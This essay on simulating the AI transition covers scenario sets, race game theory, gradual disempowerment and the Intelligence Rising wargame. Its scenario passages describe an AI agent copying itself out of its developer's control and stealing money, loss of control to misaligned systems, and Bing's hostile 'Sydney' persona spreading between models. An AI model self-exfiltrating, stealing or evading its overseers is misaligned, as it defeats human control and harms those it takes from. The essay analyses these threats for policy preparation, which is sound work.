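# Simulating the Transition to Advanced AI: Unavoidable Trade-offs and What Can Be Planned in Advance

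## What is a simulation of an AI transition, and why run one?

A simulation of an AI transition is a structured imitation of how events could unfold as artificial intelligence takes over much of the work people do now. It can be a game played around a table, a model computed from equations, or a program with software agents standing in for firms and governments. Government offices, think tanks and university groups make them, mostly to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence.

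Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. The simulations tend to focus more on people than on the AI itself, because the transition would affect jobs, the balance of power, security and how institutions make decisions.

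The UK Government Office for Science warns in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that AI could displace many workers by 2030, and that the nature of work would probably change even if progress slowed. The Centre for Future Generations points out in *The closing window for AI governance* that large technology companies have already threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic. It also worries that, while human institutions spread power among many people, someone could build an AI workforce loyal to one small group, which might make a coup possible even in an old democracy. The security worries include cheap hacking and help for people who want to make biological weapons. Governance, meaning the rules, institutions and enforcement that decide who may build and use AI, moves slowly. The EU, for example, took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

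### Four families and four purposes

A written scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. One recent example, *Europe 2031*, is a five-year story in which Europe falls behind in AI and ends up choosing between American protection, China and irrelevance.

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and respond to events that a facilitator introduces. The military version is called a wargame. Either the facilitator's judgement or a fixed rule determines the result of each player's action, a step called adjudication. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game of this kind in which players act for governments and AI companies.

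Mathematical models replace the players with equations. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, attach a small one to four written scenarios. The first step sets a ceiling $C$ for an index of economic growth:

$$C = E_0 + \alpha A + \beta R$$

Here $E_0$ is the starting value, $A$ is the level of AI and digital education, and $R$ is the level of renewable energy. The index at time $t$ then follows an S-shaped curve towards that ceiling, with some random noise on top:

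$$E_t = \frac{C}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}} + \text{noise}$$

The index climbs fastest around time $t_0$, at a pace set by the constant $k$, and then levels off near $C$. The ceiling $C$ therefore largely determines the result, and whoever picks the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ decides before the program runs how much AI can add. Serious models also use weights, though theirs are better justified.

The remaining family of simulations uses software agents. A programmer specifies how each simulated firm, regulator or voter behaves, then lets them interact and observes the results. Paz (2025), in the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends that regulators use such agent-based models to test a rule before imposing it.

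People run all of these for different reasons, which they do not always keep separate. They may want to predict how likely a future is, or to explore what could happen. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?* describes the same divide in futures studies, between Edward Cornish's forecasting, which aims at accuracy, and Jim Dator's four alternative futures, which he designed to unsettle people's assumptions. AI scenarios come in both kinds. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives odds of 5 per cent for a plateau, 50 per cent for progress at the present pace and 45 per cent for acceleration, while the Government Office for Science declines to give odds for its scenarios.

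In a rehearsal, officials practise responding to a given crisis, as in RAND's Day After exercises. The useful product is a contingency plan, a response prepared in advance for a specified event. To test a policy, analysts keep the scenario fixed and vary the policy. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that each department can add its own and see how it performs.

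Mixing up these purposes causes trouble. *Europe 2031* is meant to help Europeans find the will to steer the technology, so it is partly an attempt to persuade. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike shares the story's urgency but objects that it relies on a chain of assumptions that all have to hold. The arithmetic supports her objection. If a story needs ten independent assumptions and each is 90 per cent likely, the whole story has about a 35 per cent chance. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, which is a serious problem for a forecast but not for an exploration.

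Games have a similar limit. Hoover Institution researchers, who are building an open archive of wargames, value them for showing how and why people reached an outcome, but do not treat the outcome as a prediction. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, advises military sponsors who want a number to use another method.

Elizabeth Bartels, who has co-directed the Center for Gaming at the research institute RAND, sorted policy games into four types in her 2020 work on games for national security. Suppose a finance ministry fears AI-driven attacks on banks. In a system exploration game, it would bring bankers, engineers and regulators together to find out how the parts of the problem connect. In an alternative conditions game, it would run the same crisis twice, once with two weeks' warning and once with none, and compare what the players did. In an innovation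 game, it would ask players to come up with new responses. In an evaluation game, it would give players its existing plan and look for where the plan fails. If the ministry wanted to check its plan but commissioned an exploration game, it would learn little about the plan.

### Why forecasts are not enough

One reason to simulate an AI transition is that prediction has a poor record. Avin (2024), who co-wrote the Intelligence Rising study, writes that experts' predictions tend to fare badly because experts have biases, see only part of the picture, and miss changes in trends and feedback that nobody has spotted. When experts disagree, their audience may fail to act. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories and Berkeley, describe the same difficulty in national security as a "complexity-scarcity gap". The situations that matter are too complex to model from first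 principles, and there are too few past cases to estimate the missing numbers, with none for a transition to AGI.

Societies cannot safely learn from some AI accidents the way aviation learned from its crashes, which makes bad odds matter more. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations also suspects that governments will cooperate seriously only after an incident bad enough to force their leaders into it. A rehearsal can give leaders the same fright with far less harm.

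Time may also be short. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become about three times more efficient, for a combined yearly gain of 12 to 15 times. If that held, effective computing power would grow more than a thousandfold in the three years that a law like the AI Act takes. According to the Government Office for Science, the software tasks that leading models finish about half the time had grown to twelve hours of work by February 2026, from minutes a few years earlier. It adds that this is one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, a special report from a Canadian think tank that worked with the government's Privy Council Office, recommends that governments act immediately.

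A simulation can also help anticipate what other people might do. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, remarked that no analyst, however rigorous, can list the ideas that would never occur to him. Paz gives a regulatory example in which a government puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and firms respond by splitting a product into modules, rebranding it or passing the risk to their customers. Compliance goes up, but the harm moves somewhere with less monitoring. One person working alone might foresee one or two of these moves, but a group assigned to get around the rule will find more.

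If history is too sparse to support a forecast, it is also too sparse to check a simulation. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that models built despite this lack of data come out too simple or are biased by the modeller's assumptions. Avin, who has a stake in these methods, still asks that role-plays be realistic and draw on data. A national security game designer in War on the Rocks recommends pairing games with modelling and exercises, since each produces a different kind of evidence. The argument from sparse history does support running a simulation to discover what one has overlooked.

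### From nuclear war to oil

Cold War strategists faced the same shortage of cases. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so there was no historical record from which to estimate how one would unfold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace scenario analysis to the 1960s and Herman Kahn, who pioneered it at RAND. Other researchers ran games simulating nuclear catastrophes in the same decade.

Businesses took up the idea after the oil crisis of 1973. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell had thought through futures in which cheap oil stopped flowing, and when the shock came the company got through it far better than its competitors. Pierre Wack, who had led the work, published his account in 1985 and made the technique famous. In his approach, which is called intuitive logics and descends from Kahn's, planners reason about which forces matter and how they might combine, then write plausible stories without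 computing odds. One firm's success in one crisis is weak evidence for a method, especially since companies that prepared for the wrong shock have had less reason to write about it.

### How to build a set of futures

The simplest way to build scenarios is to choose two important but uncertain factors and use them as the axes of a grid, which gives four possible futures. OECD (2024) used safety and responsibility for one axis and inclusion and access for the other. Its ideal future has both, its worst has neither, and in the other two governments sacrifice one to get the other. The grid is easy to remember but leaves out nearly every other factor.

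The number of possible futures doubles with each yes-or-no question, so $n$ questions give $2^n$ combinations. The Government Office for Science began its first scenario set in 2023 with five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and again five scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations' scenario set, started from nine questions, which gave 512 combinations.

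The Centre for Future Generations' simulation is a good example because the team has published its method. The team listed 25 factors that could change a major policy decision and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes. It defined each of the nine precisely enough to allow a yes-or-no answer. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Alignment is making an AI system try to do what its developers or operators intend, and "scalable alignment" means that a known method still achieves this when humans can no longer judge the system's work. A "multilateral agreement" needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China.

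The team then narrowed the 512 combinations by ruling out certain pairs of answers. Excluding a single pair removes 128 combinations, so a few judgements account for most of the cuts. One rule excluded an arms race without automated AI research, on the ground that governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains that such research brings. That is debatable, since states have also raced to build battleships. Another rule excluded worlds with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse of them. The team made this rule because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought the excluded worlds were unlikely. The finished scenarios are therefore not evidence that powerful open models lead to large-scale misuse, because the team assumed that they would.

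The team kept about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and took comments from 20 outside experts, none with direct ties to industry. The draft had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers persuaded the team that a long armed standoff was equally worth considering. The team thought about assigning likelihoods to the storylines but decided not to. It did add growth rates for the largest training run, to illustrate the stories rather than test them. The rates range from 2.5-fold a year in the slowest story to 3.5-fold in the fastest, and growth slows over time in both.

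### Five futures and what they would require

The published version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, sorts the stories by two variables, pace and control. Pace describes whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off into narrower tools. Control describes whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. These variables are a guide for readers and only loosely fit the stories, which are built on nine underlying questions. There are five stories, each with two endings, rather than one for each of the four combinations of pace and control, and no main storyline puts one developer in charge.

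| Scenario | Pace | Who controls leading AI | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many developers, with strong open models | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | Gradual | Five American firms | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Fast | A few firms, under international limits | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | Fast | State-backed American and Chinese projects | Hot war; Multipolar world |
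| Take-off | Fast | An American and a Chinese firm in the lead | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data and investors lose patience. In the good ending, the outcome is mildly disappointing, but people have time to adapt. In the bad ending, one last giant training run succeeds, an open-weight rival follows four months later, and a research collective removes the rival's safeguards. Ransomware then overwhelms shops, logistics networks and town halls. Routine improvements to small organisations' cyber defences would have helped, but they needed to be in place before the open-weight model was released.

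The two endings of Big AI depend largely on whether Europe has an alternative to American AI. In one, a European company trains a competitive model on European computers, which limits the damage when an American firm leaves the continent. In the other, American firms pause their services during a fight over regulation, and Europe has nothing to switch to. Competition policy and public investment in computing are the obvious ways to prepare.

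Diplomacy begins when an AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000 before anyone shuts it down. Governments then try to coordinate, which means getting actors with partly opposed interests to agree on a common plan and keep to it. The US and China restrict the release of stronger models. In the good ending, researchers use the time to find ways to detect deception in AI systems, and a licensing treaty follows. In the bad ending, the release ban keeps outside scientists away from the models they need to study, alignment research stalls, and both governments begin to loosen the ban. A government preparing for this future would need both a pause on releases and a plan for how to use it.

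The Arms race lacks verification, the technical or institutional means of checking that a party keeps an agreement. China offers a mutual halt to military AI in July 2028. The US refuses because it could not check compliance, and a month later Chinese forces invade or blockade Taiwan, depending on the ending. By then, safety work has already been pushed aside by race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster and check less because each fears the other will finish first. Inspectors and tamper-proof chips take years to arrange, so work on them would have to start before the crisis.

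In Take-off, the strangest of the five, AI systems run their own research, and terrorists nearly succeed with an engineered virus because one laboratory makes DNA without screening its orders. The need for screening is easy to see. A harder problem is telling whether AI systems are aligned. The story's endings share the same history up to 2030 and differ in whether the systems had ever been aligned, as most safety researchers in the story believe they were. Officials would need a way to tell before they handed over control, and nobody in the story has one.

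These requirements conflict. Open models protect Europe in Big AI but help its attackers in Plateau and Take-off. Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* calls this a strategic trap, because policymakers who bet heavily on one outcome are unprepared for the others. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues therefore looked for measures that do reasonably well in every scenario. They tested more than forty candidates, according to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, and kept twenty in *AI Preparedness* after also weighing how urgent, how politically feasible and how hard to implement each one was. The strict form of such a measure is a no-regret action, which is worth taking whichever of the considered scenarios comes true.

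The dates in these stories are now outdated, as the team stopped adding material in April 2025. In Plateau, AI agents still lose track of long tasks through 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the twelve-hour figure. A slowdown is still possible, though, and two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios from June 2026 assume one.

### The objection from present harms

Some people who work on the harms of AI systems already in use think these simulations are a distraction. Officials have limited time and money, and an afternoon spent on a superintelligence in 2032 takes time away from biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and the workers whom AI is replacing today. These problems already have victims, while those in the scenario may never exist. The complaint is also partly political, since talk of godlike future machines suits companies that would rather not discuss their current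 products.

People who write scenarios reply that the better sets do not depend on AGI. The Centre for Future Generations holds that business as usual would not continue even with present technology, because wide use of current AI would be enough to change work and culture. The Government Office for Science says that existing harms could worsen significantly, and that cyberattacks or dependence on AI could do serious damage without any dramatic gain in capability. In its Open Frontier scenario, progress slows but security measures still struggle to contain the harm. Much of the preparation for present and future risks also overlaps. For example, good cyber defences make a hospital safer from criminals now and from whatever threats exist in 2030.

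The reply works against the claim that scenarios are science fiction, but it is weaker against the concern that they draw attention away from present harms. The Centre for Future Generations admits that it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and most effects on particular sectors, which is where present harms occur. The Government Office for Science also keeps its scenarios broad and leaves each department to work out the implications for its own area. The objection loses most of its force if departments do that work, but the critics have a point if departments read only the chapter on Take-off.

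## What would aligned AI still leave unsettled?

In the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race story, the mutual halt failed for lack of verification, which better-behaved AI would not have fixed. Much of the trouble in these scenarios comes from what people do with AI systems that work as intended.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, uses the narrower term "intent alignment". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An assistant who books the wrong flight because she misheard the date would pass this test, but one who books a more expensive flight because the airline pays her a commission would fail it. Since the test concerns motives, an intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes or do harm on request. For example, a dictator's AI is intent-aligned if it does its best to find dissidents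 when he asks it to.

Alignment is arguably the first step, because any plan for using AI well assumes that the AI does what somebody wants. Christiano said in the same interview that failing at it completely would destroy nearly all the value of the future, though he added that AI could also go badly in other ways. In a separate talk, he described alignment research as part of a broader project of making AI go well. Holden Karnofsky puts misaligned AI first in his list of the issues that AI raises, in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, and remarks that the other issues seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity.

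An intent-aligned AI serves its operator, but people still have to decide who the operators are, what they may use it for and how they should treat one another. Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that an AI serves human values in general. By that definition, an AI that helped its owner break a treaty might count as misaligned. The problem is no smaller under the broader definition, because researchers would have to settle whose values count before they could call an AI aligned.

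### Two loyal advisers

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have a perfectly loyal AI adviser. Each state can either slow its AI development to make it safer, or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's adviser considers what B might do. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, so a loyal adviser recommends it. B's adviser reasons the same way, so both states race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither adviser has made a mistake or hidden anything, yet both states would do better if their advisers disobeyed and recommended slowing down.

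A promise alone does not help, because each adviser would recommend breaking it. Now suppose that inspectors catch a racing state with probability $p$, and that getting caught costs it $L$. If B keeps to the deal, A can expect $4 - pL$ from racing and 3 from restraint. Restraint holds when

$$3 \geq 4 - pL, \quad \text{which means} \quad pL \geq 1.$$

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 2 to deter them. If they catch one in ten, it must be at least 10, which is more than anything else at stake in the game. The penalty also has to come before the violator gains a decisive lead. After that, the state may be too strong for anyone to punish, in which case $L$ is zero and even perfect inspection would not deter it.

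The penalty's effect also depends on which states it applies to. If it applies to any state that races, the same condition makes restraint worthwhile even against a racing rival, because $2 - pL$ is then at most 1. If it applies only to a state that betrays a cooperative partner, two suspicious states can remain in a race that neither wants.

Solving alignment could make this worse. Suppose alignment is unsolved and racing carries a chance $q$ of an accident that lowers the racing state's payoff by $D$. Racing against a restrained rival then yields $4 - qD$, so a leader who thinks $qD$ is greater than 1 will slow down even without inspectors. Aligned AI removes much of that accident risk, and with it a reason for caution. This effect depends on leaders taking the risk seriously, which many may not. The payoffs are also invented, and real governments may not know their own. But the example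 still shows that loyal AI doesn't necessarily lead to a good outcome for the people it serves.

### Power and pay

The two states in the example start out equal, but Karnofsky worries about what happens when one is ahead. If AI packed hundreds of years of technological progress into a few months, a country with a lead of a few months could end up with technology effectively centuries ahead of everyone else's. Alignment would make that country's AI more dependable, which would mainly benefit whoever runs the country.

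Giving everyone powerful AI is also risky. Karnofsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that easy tools for biological engineering could let anyone with basic training kill millions. A perfectly loyal AI would greatly help someone who wanted to do that. Developers can make a model refuse some requests, but somebody has to choose which ones, and that choice is also a decision about power.

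If AI systems deserve rights, someone has to decide whether they can vote, and how elections would work if a candidate's supporters could copy themselves a billion times. Karnofsky suggests setting principles for such cases before the copying starts, since early decisions could last a long time.

For most people, income is more pressing. Workers have received about 60 per cent of America's national income for over a century. If AI can do nearly all their work for less, that share could fall towards zero. People who own shares or land would still have an income, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the research discussed below, argues that this would keep humans as a group rich. All the income goes to the owners of capital if AI systems earn no wages, and governments can tax any wages they do earn at more than 50 per cent.

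A gain for humanity as a whole would not guarantee that each person could pay rent. Someone with no assets would depend on government support, and they could no longer threaten to stop working if the government withdrew it. People in countries without large AI companies would be even worse off, because their own governments would have little to tax and the American or Chinese government would have little reason to send them money.

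### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these problems could worsen one another until people permanently lost control of their societies, even if no AI system rebelled. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them alive, educated and reasonably cooperative, whatever its leaders think of them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

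In the economy, the process begins with ordinary competition. A firm that insists on human staff and close human oversight loses business to one that does not. AI workers are cheap to copy and need no sleep, and employers do not have to pay them a minimum wage. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so skilled humans become scarcer and automation becomes even more attractive. As wages disappear, households buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and firms give less weight to what households want.

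Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today, with cheap goods and generous benefits, but have less and less say in where the economy is going. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

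Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that relies on oil or similar revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can often ignore their people and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI profits could put every government in that position. Automated police and armies would also remove the old safeguard that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the results.

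The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as spreading from person to person, a little like organisms. Ideologies that ruined their believers have tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If AI systems produce, spread and consume much of the culture, that limit weakens. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This behaviour did little harm, and companies now usually modify their public models to prevent it. The example therefore shows that such a pattern can spread among AI systems, but not that it can escape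 human control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to restrain companies, and voters may fail to restrain governments, because influence runs in both directions. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same with far more of it. Solving one problem can also create another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but gains power over citizens it used to depend on.

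Intent alignment does not stop this process, because the process does not depend on AI disobeying anyone. A manager who automates her office and a minister who automates the tax service both get what they asked for. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it first, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and how many major company decisions AI systems make. They also propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Limits on AI cost money, though, so firms will look for ways around them. As in the two-state game, countries that adopt limits alone will fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and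 colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

### How convincing is the argument?

The paper offers a plausible chain of causes, supported mostly by history and analogy. Its best evidence is probably the comparison with oil states, but even there the effect doesn't always occur. Norway found oil after it had built strong democratic institutions, and it is still a democracy.

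Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People form unions and parties, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists.

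This is a fair complaint about how the story is told. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they explain why AI might make protest harder. But they spend little time on what workers and voters would do while employers and governments still needed them. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and he says his historical cases are meant to illustrate patterns, not to imply that AI will repeat them. His point is useful for anyone designing a simulation, because a game in which the public has no moves will tend to produce gradual disempowerment whether or not it is likely in reality.

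*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would, because the heads of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful AI systems to warn them and strong reasons to act on the warnings. Its author guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That number comes from a couple of days of rough notes, so it deserves little weight. The reasoning behind it is stronger, because Kulveit and colleagues never explain in much detail how the people at the very top would lose control. The distinction matters less for everyone else, since a citizen with no income or influence gains little if a few dozen people are still in charge.

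### Could aligned AI solve coordination?

Aligned AI might be capable enough to find a way out of these traps, most simply by giving good advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that only a few states and companies would need to cooperate, that their AI systems could warn them of disaster, and that they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Repetition does help. Suppose the two states play the game above over and over, and each threatens to race for ever if the other cheats. A cheat then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a state that keeps to the deal gets 3 every time. If each round counts $w$ times as much as the one before it, with $w$ below 1, restraint pays when

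$$\frac{3}{1-w} \geq 4 + \frac{2w}{1-w}, \quad \text{which means} \quad w \geq \frac{1}{2}.$$

Reasonably patient states could therefore cooperate without inspectors, as long as each could see afterwards what the other had done. But the threat of retaliation loses its force if one successful sprint could decide the contest, because the loser could not carry it out. Many people expect a race to superintelligence to work this way. Good advice does not always lead states to cooperate either. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and still struggle to cut emissions together.

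*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, makes a more ambitious proposal. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough, which it usually isn't. Suppose a detour would cost a delivery company \$3, and the residents of a shorter street would together accept \$2 to put up with the truck's fumes. Both sides would gain if the company paid the residents \$2.50 to drive through. Nobody arranges this today, because finding the residents and agreeing on a price would cost far more than \$3.

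Krier wants everyone to have a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can bargain for them in a split second. In his version, the truck's agent checks the street's price and decides whether to pay or go round. Ten thousand residents could organise against a polluting factory almost instantly, whereas today most would never hear of the plan. Homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into a single offer. Krier would tax owners on the value they claim, to discourage absurd demands. He also suggests subsidising agents for people who cannot afford a good one.

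Other economists share some of this optimism. *The Coasean Singularity?* expects AI agents to greatly reduce the cost of making deals, but also expects firms to design these agents and profit from them. An agent that earns its maker a commission may not fully serve its user's interests. One reader of Krier's essay points out that some friction is useful. Job applications used to take effort, and employers could learn something about applicants from that effort, but AI has made it trivial to send hundreds of tailored CVs.

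Krier acknowledges limits to his system. A court has to make the delivery company pay if it breaks its word. Voters and judges have to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or the company starts with a right to pollute, which affects who ends up rich. Nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, so Krier leaves such risks to the state. A government can always break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them. Krier hopes that automated audits would make this politically damaging, but somebody would still have to act on the audits. He mentions disputes between states only as something agents might help with "perhaps one day".

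That last limit matters most for an AI race. Krier's agents would make a deal easier to find, but the two states already know what the deal is, and both would prefer a payoff of 3 to one of 2. They lack a high enough chance of detecting cheating and a penalty that someone will enforce. AI could help with detection by searching satellite images or monitoring data centres, but governments would still have to let inspectors in and agree on the penalty for cheating.

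Within a country, where courts exist, personal agents look more promising, but they may not put people on equal terms with large organisations. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, uses the example of a citizen suing a large company. Today both sides have human lawyers, so the citizen's lawyer can sometimes outsmart the company's. If the lawyers are AIs, the side that can afford more computing power will probably have the better one. A company's agents can also share information and work towards one goal, while citizens' agents have to reconcile millions of different wishes.

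The co-author thinks that personal agents would help a little but that people also need a state committed to keeping them powerful. He wanted to test how strong and weak AI negotiators fare against each other, but lack of funding reduced the experiments to almost nothing. His view therefore remains largely untested, as does a commenter's opposing view that citizens' agents could coordinate much better than human negotiators ever have. The experiment seems worth funding, since both Krier's proposal and the objection to it depend on the result.

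### First in time, or only in logic?

Some people think that "alignment first" gets the order backwards, because alignment research takes time and a race leaves little of it. If researchers need six more years to solve alignment and the race will produce dangerous AI in four, governments have to delay that AI by two years for alignment to be solved in time. If researchers need only three years, no delay is necessary. Nobody knows either number, so waiting for alignment before starting on governance is risky. Karnofsky's list of options also includes slowing down, because society may not adapt well to very rapid change. But a delay helps alignment only if researchers can use it, as the two endings of the Diplomacy story illustrate.

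Some agreements are also easier to reach early. Karnofsky suggests that equally matched rivals could agree in advance to share the gains, whoever wins. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by racing. If both have an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from racing and 50 from an equal split, so both should sign. Once one side has a 90 per cent chance, it expects 80 from racing and has no reason to accept 50. Karnofsky says he does not know whether anyone could enforce such a deal, and a winner with overwhelming power would be tempted to break it.

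*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving the slower problems until later. A sudden AI takeover or coup may give no second chance, whereas a gradual loss of influence would leave time to study the problem as it appeared, with the help of better AI. Karnofsky has related doubts about preparing too early. He is not sure a basic income would be easier to pass today than after mass unemployment arrives, and he thinks policies designed now may not suit a world that has changed completely.

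Waiting is sensible when people will still be able to act later, but gradual disempowerment erodes that ability. Workers can strike while employers need them, and voters have more leverage over a government that depends on their taxes. Norway had its institutions in place before it found oil. If a country waited until AI profits paid for everything, its citizens might have little left to bargain with.

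An agreement about how states may use their AI systems depends on alignment, because it is worthless if the systems do not obey them. But states should not wait for alignment before making other agreements. Slowing AI development or inspecting data centres does not require aligned AI, and may give researchers the time to produce it. A deal to share the gains has to come even earlier, while neither side knows who will win.

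## What happens when people play out the AI race?

States A and B had two moves each and no way to talk to each other. Real governments can bargain, spy, bribe and bluff, and a tabletop exercise lets people try all of these against opponents who want to beat them. Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running exercises on AI, goes back to a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. One of the players was Shahar Avin, who works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. The game is mainly a teaching tool, and one of its stated aims is to make very powerful AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials, company staff and students.

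### A game of Intelligence Rising

A session takes about four hours. Usually eight to twelve players split into four teams, two for governments (the US and China) and two for technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Within a team, one person might play the president and another the president's AI adviser. Each round represents two years, and CSER says games often cover ten to fourteen years, or five to seven rounds.

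The teams begin each round by negotiating, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team gets two policy actions, which can be anything the players can put into words, such as an export ban, a treaty offer or a bribe. It also divides up its research effort, and it can keep its actions or its research secret. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves at once and describes the world that follows.

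Teams do research to move up a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances depend on others. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Progress brings useful products but also "concerns", harmful side effects that players can spend actions on. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change daily life as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

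Every team also has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. The facilitator decides whether a hack succeeds, for example, by comparing the two sides' cyber scores and rolling dice.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list many sample moves, which can be combined into a plausible game. Alphabet spends the early rounds poaching researchers, while the Chinese government breaks into its network to follow the work. In the middle rounds, China nationalises Tencent, and the US government persuades Alphabet to join a public-private partnership. Both governments then sign a treaty to stop research until the safety work is done. The facilitator secretly asks each team whether it will comply, and Alphabet, which is ahead, says no. Chinese spies find out, and China and Tencent attack Alphabet's systems together. The attack fails on a dice roll, and Alphabet deploys its AI.

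One last roll decides whether the new system is safe. If several teams deploy in the final round, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If every system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a figure invented for illustration, the ending would be good 80 per cent of the time with one team deploying, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. A close finish therefore makes a bad ending more likely, even if every team is equally careful. Close finishes are also common, partly because any team can build on published research and partly because the facilitator can introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery.

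### Forty-three games and three facilitators

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Futures* in 2025, covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the games, each wrote down the patterns they had noticed, and a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led a session in which they sorted these into groups. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games, and for about a quarter of the games there was also a report to the client. The study therefore doesn't tally what happened in each game. It mostly describes things as happening "often", "usually" or in "a few" games, and seldom gives a number.

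The three facilitators acknowledge that they all helped design the game and decided how players' moves turned out. They also acknowledge that they compared notes over the years, so their recollections are not independent.

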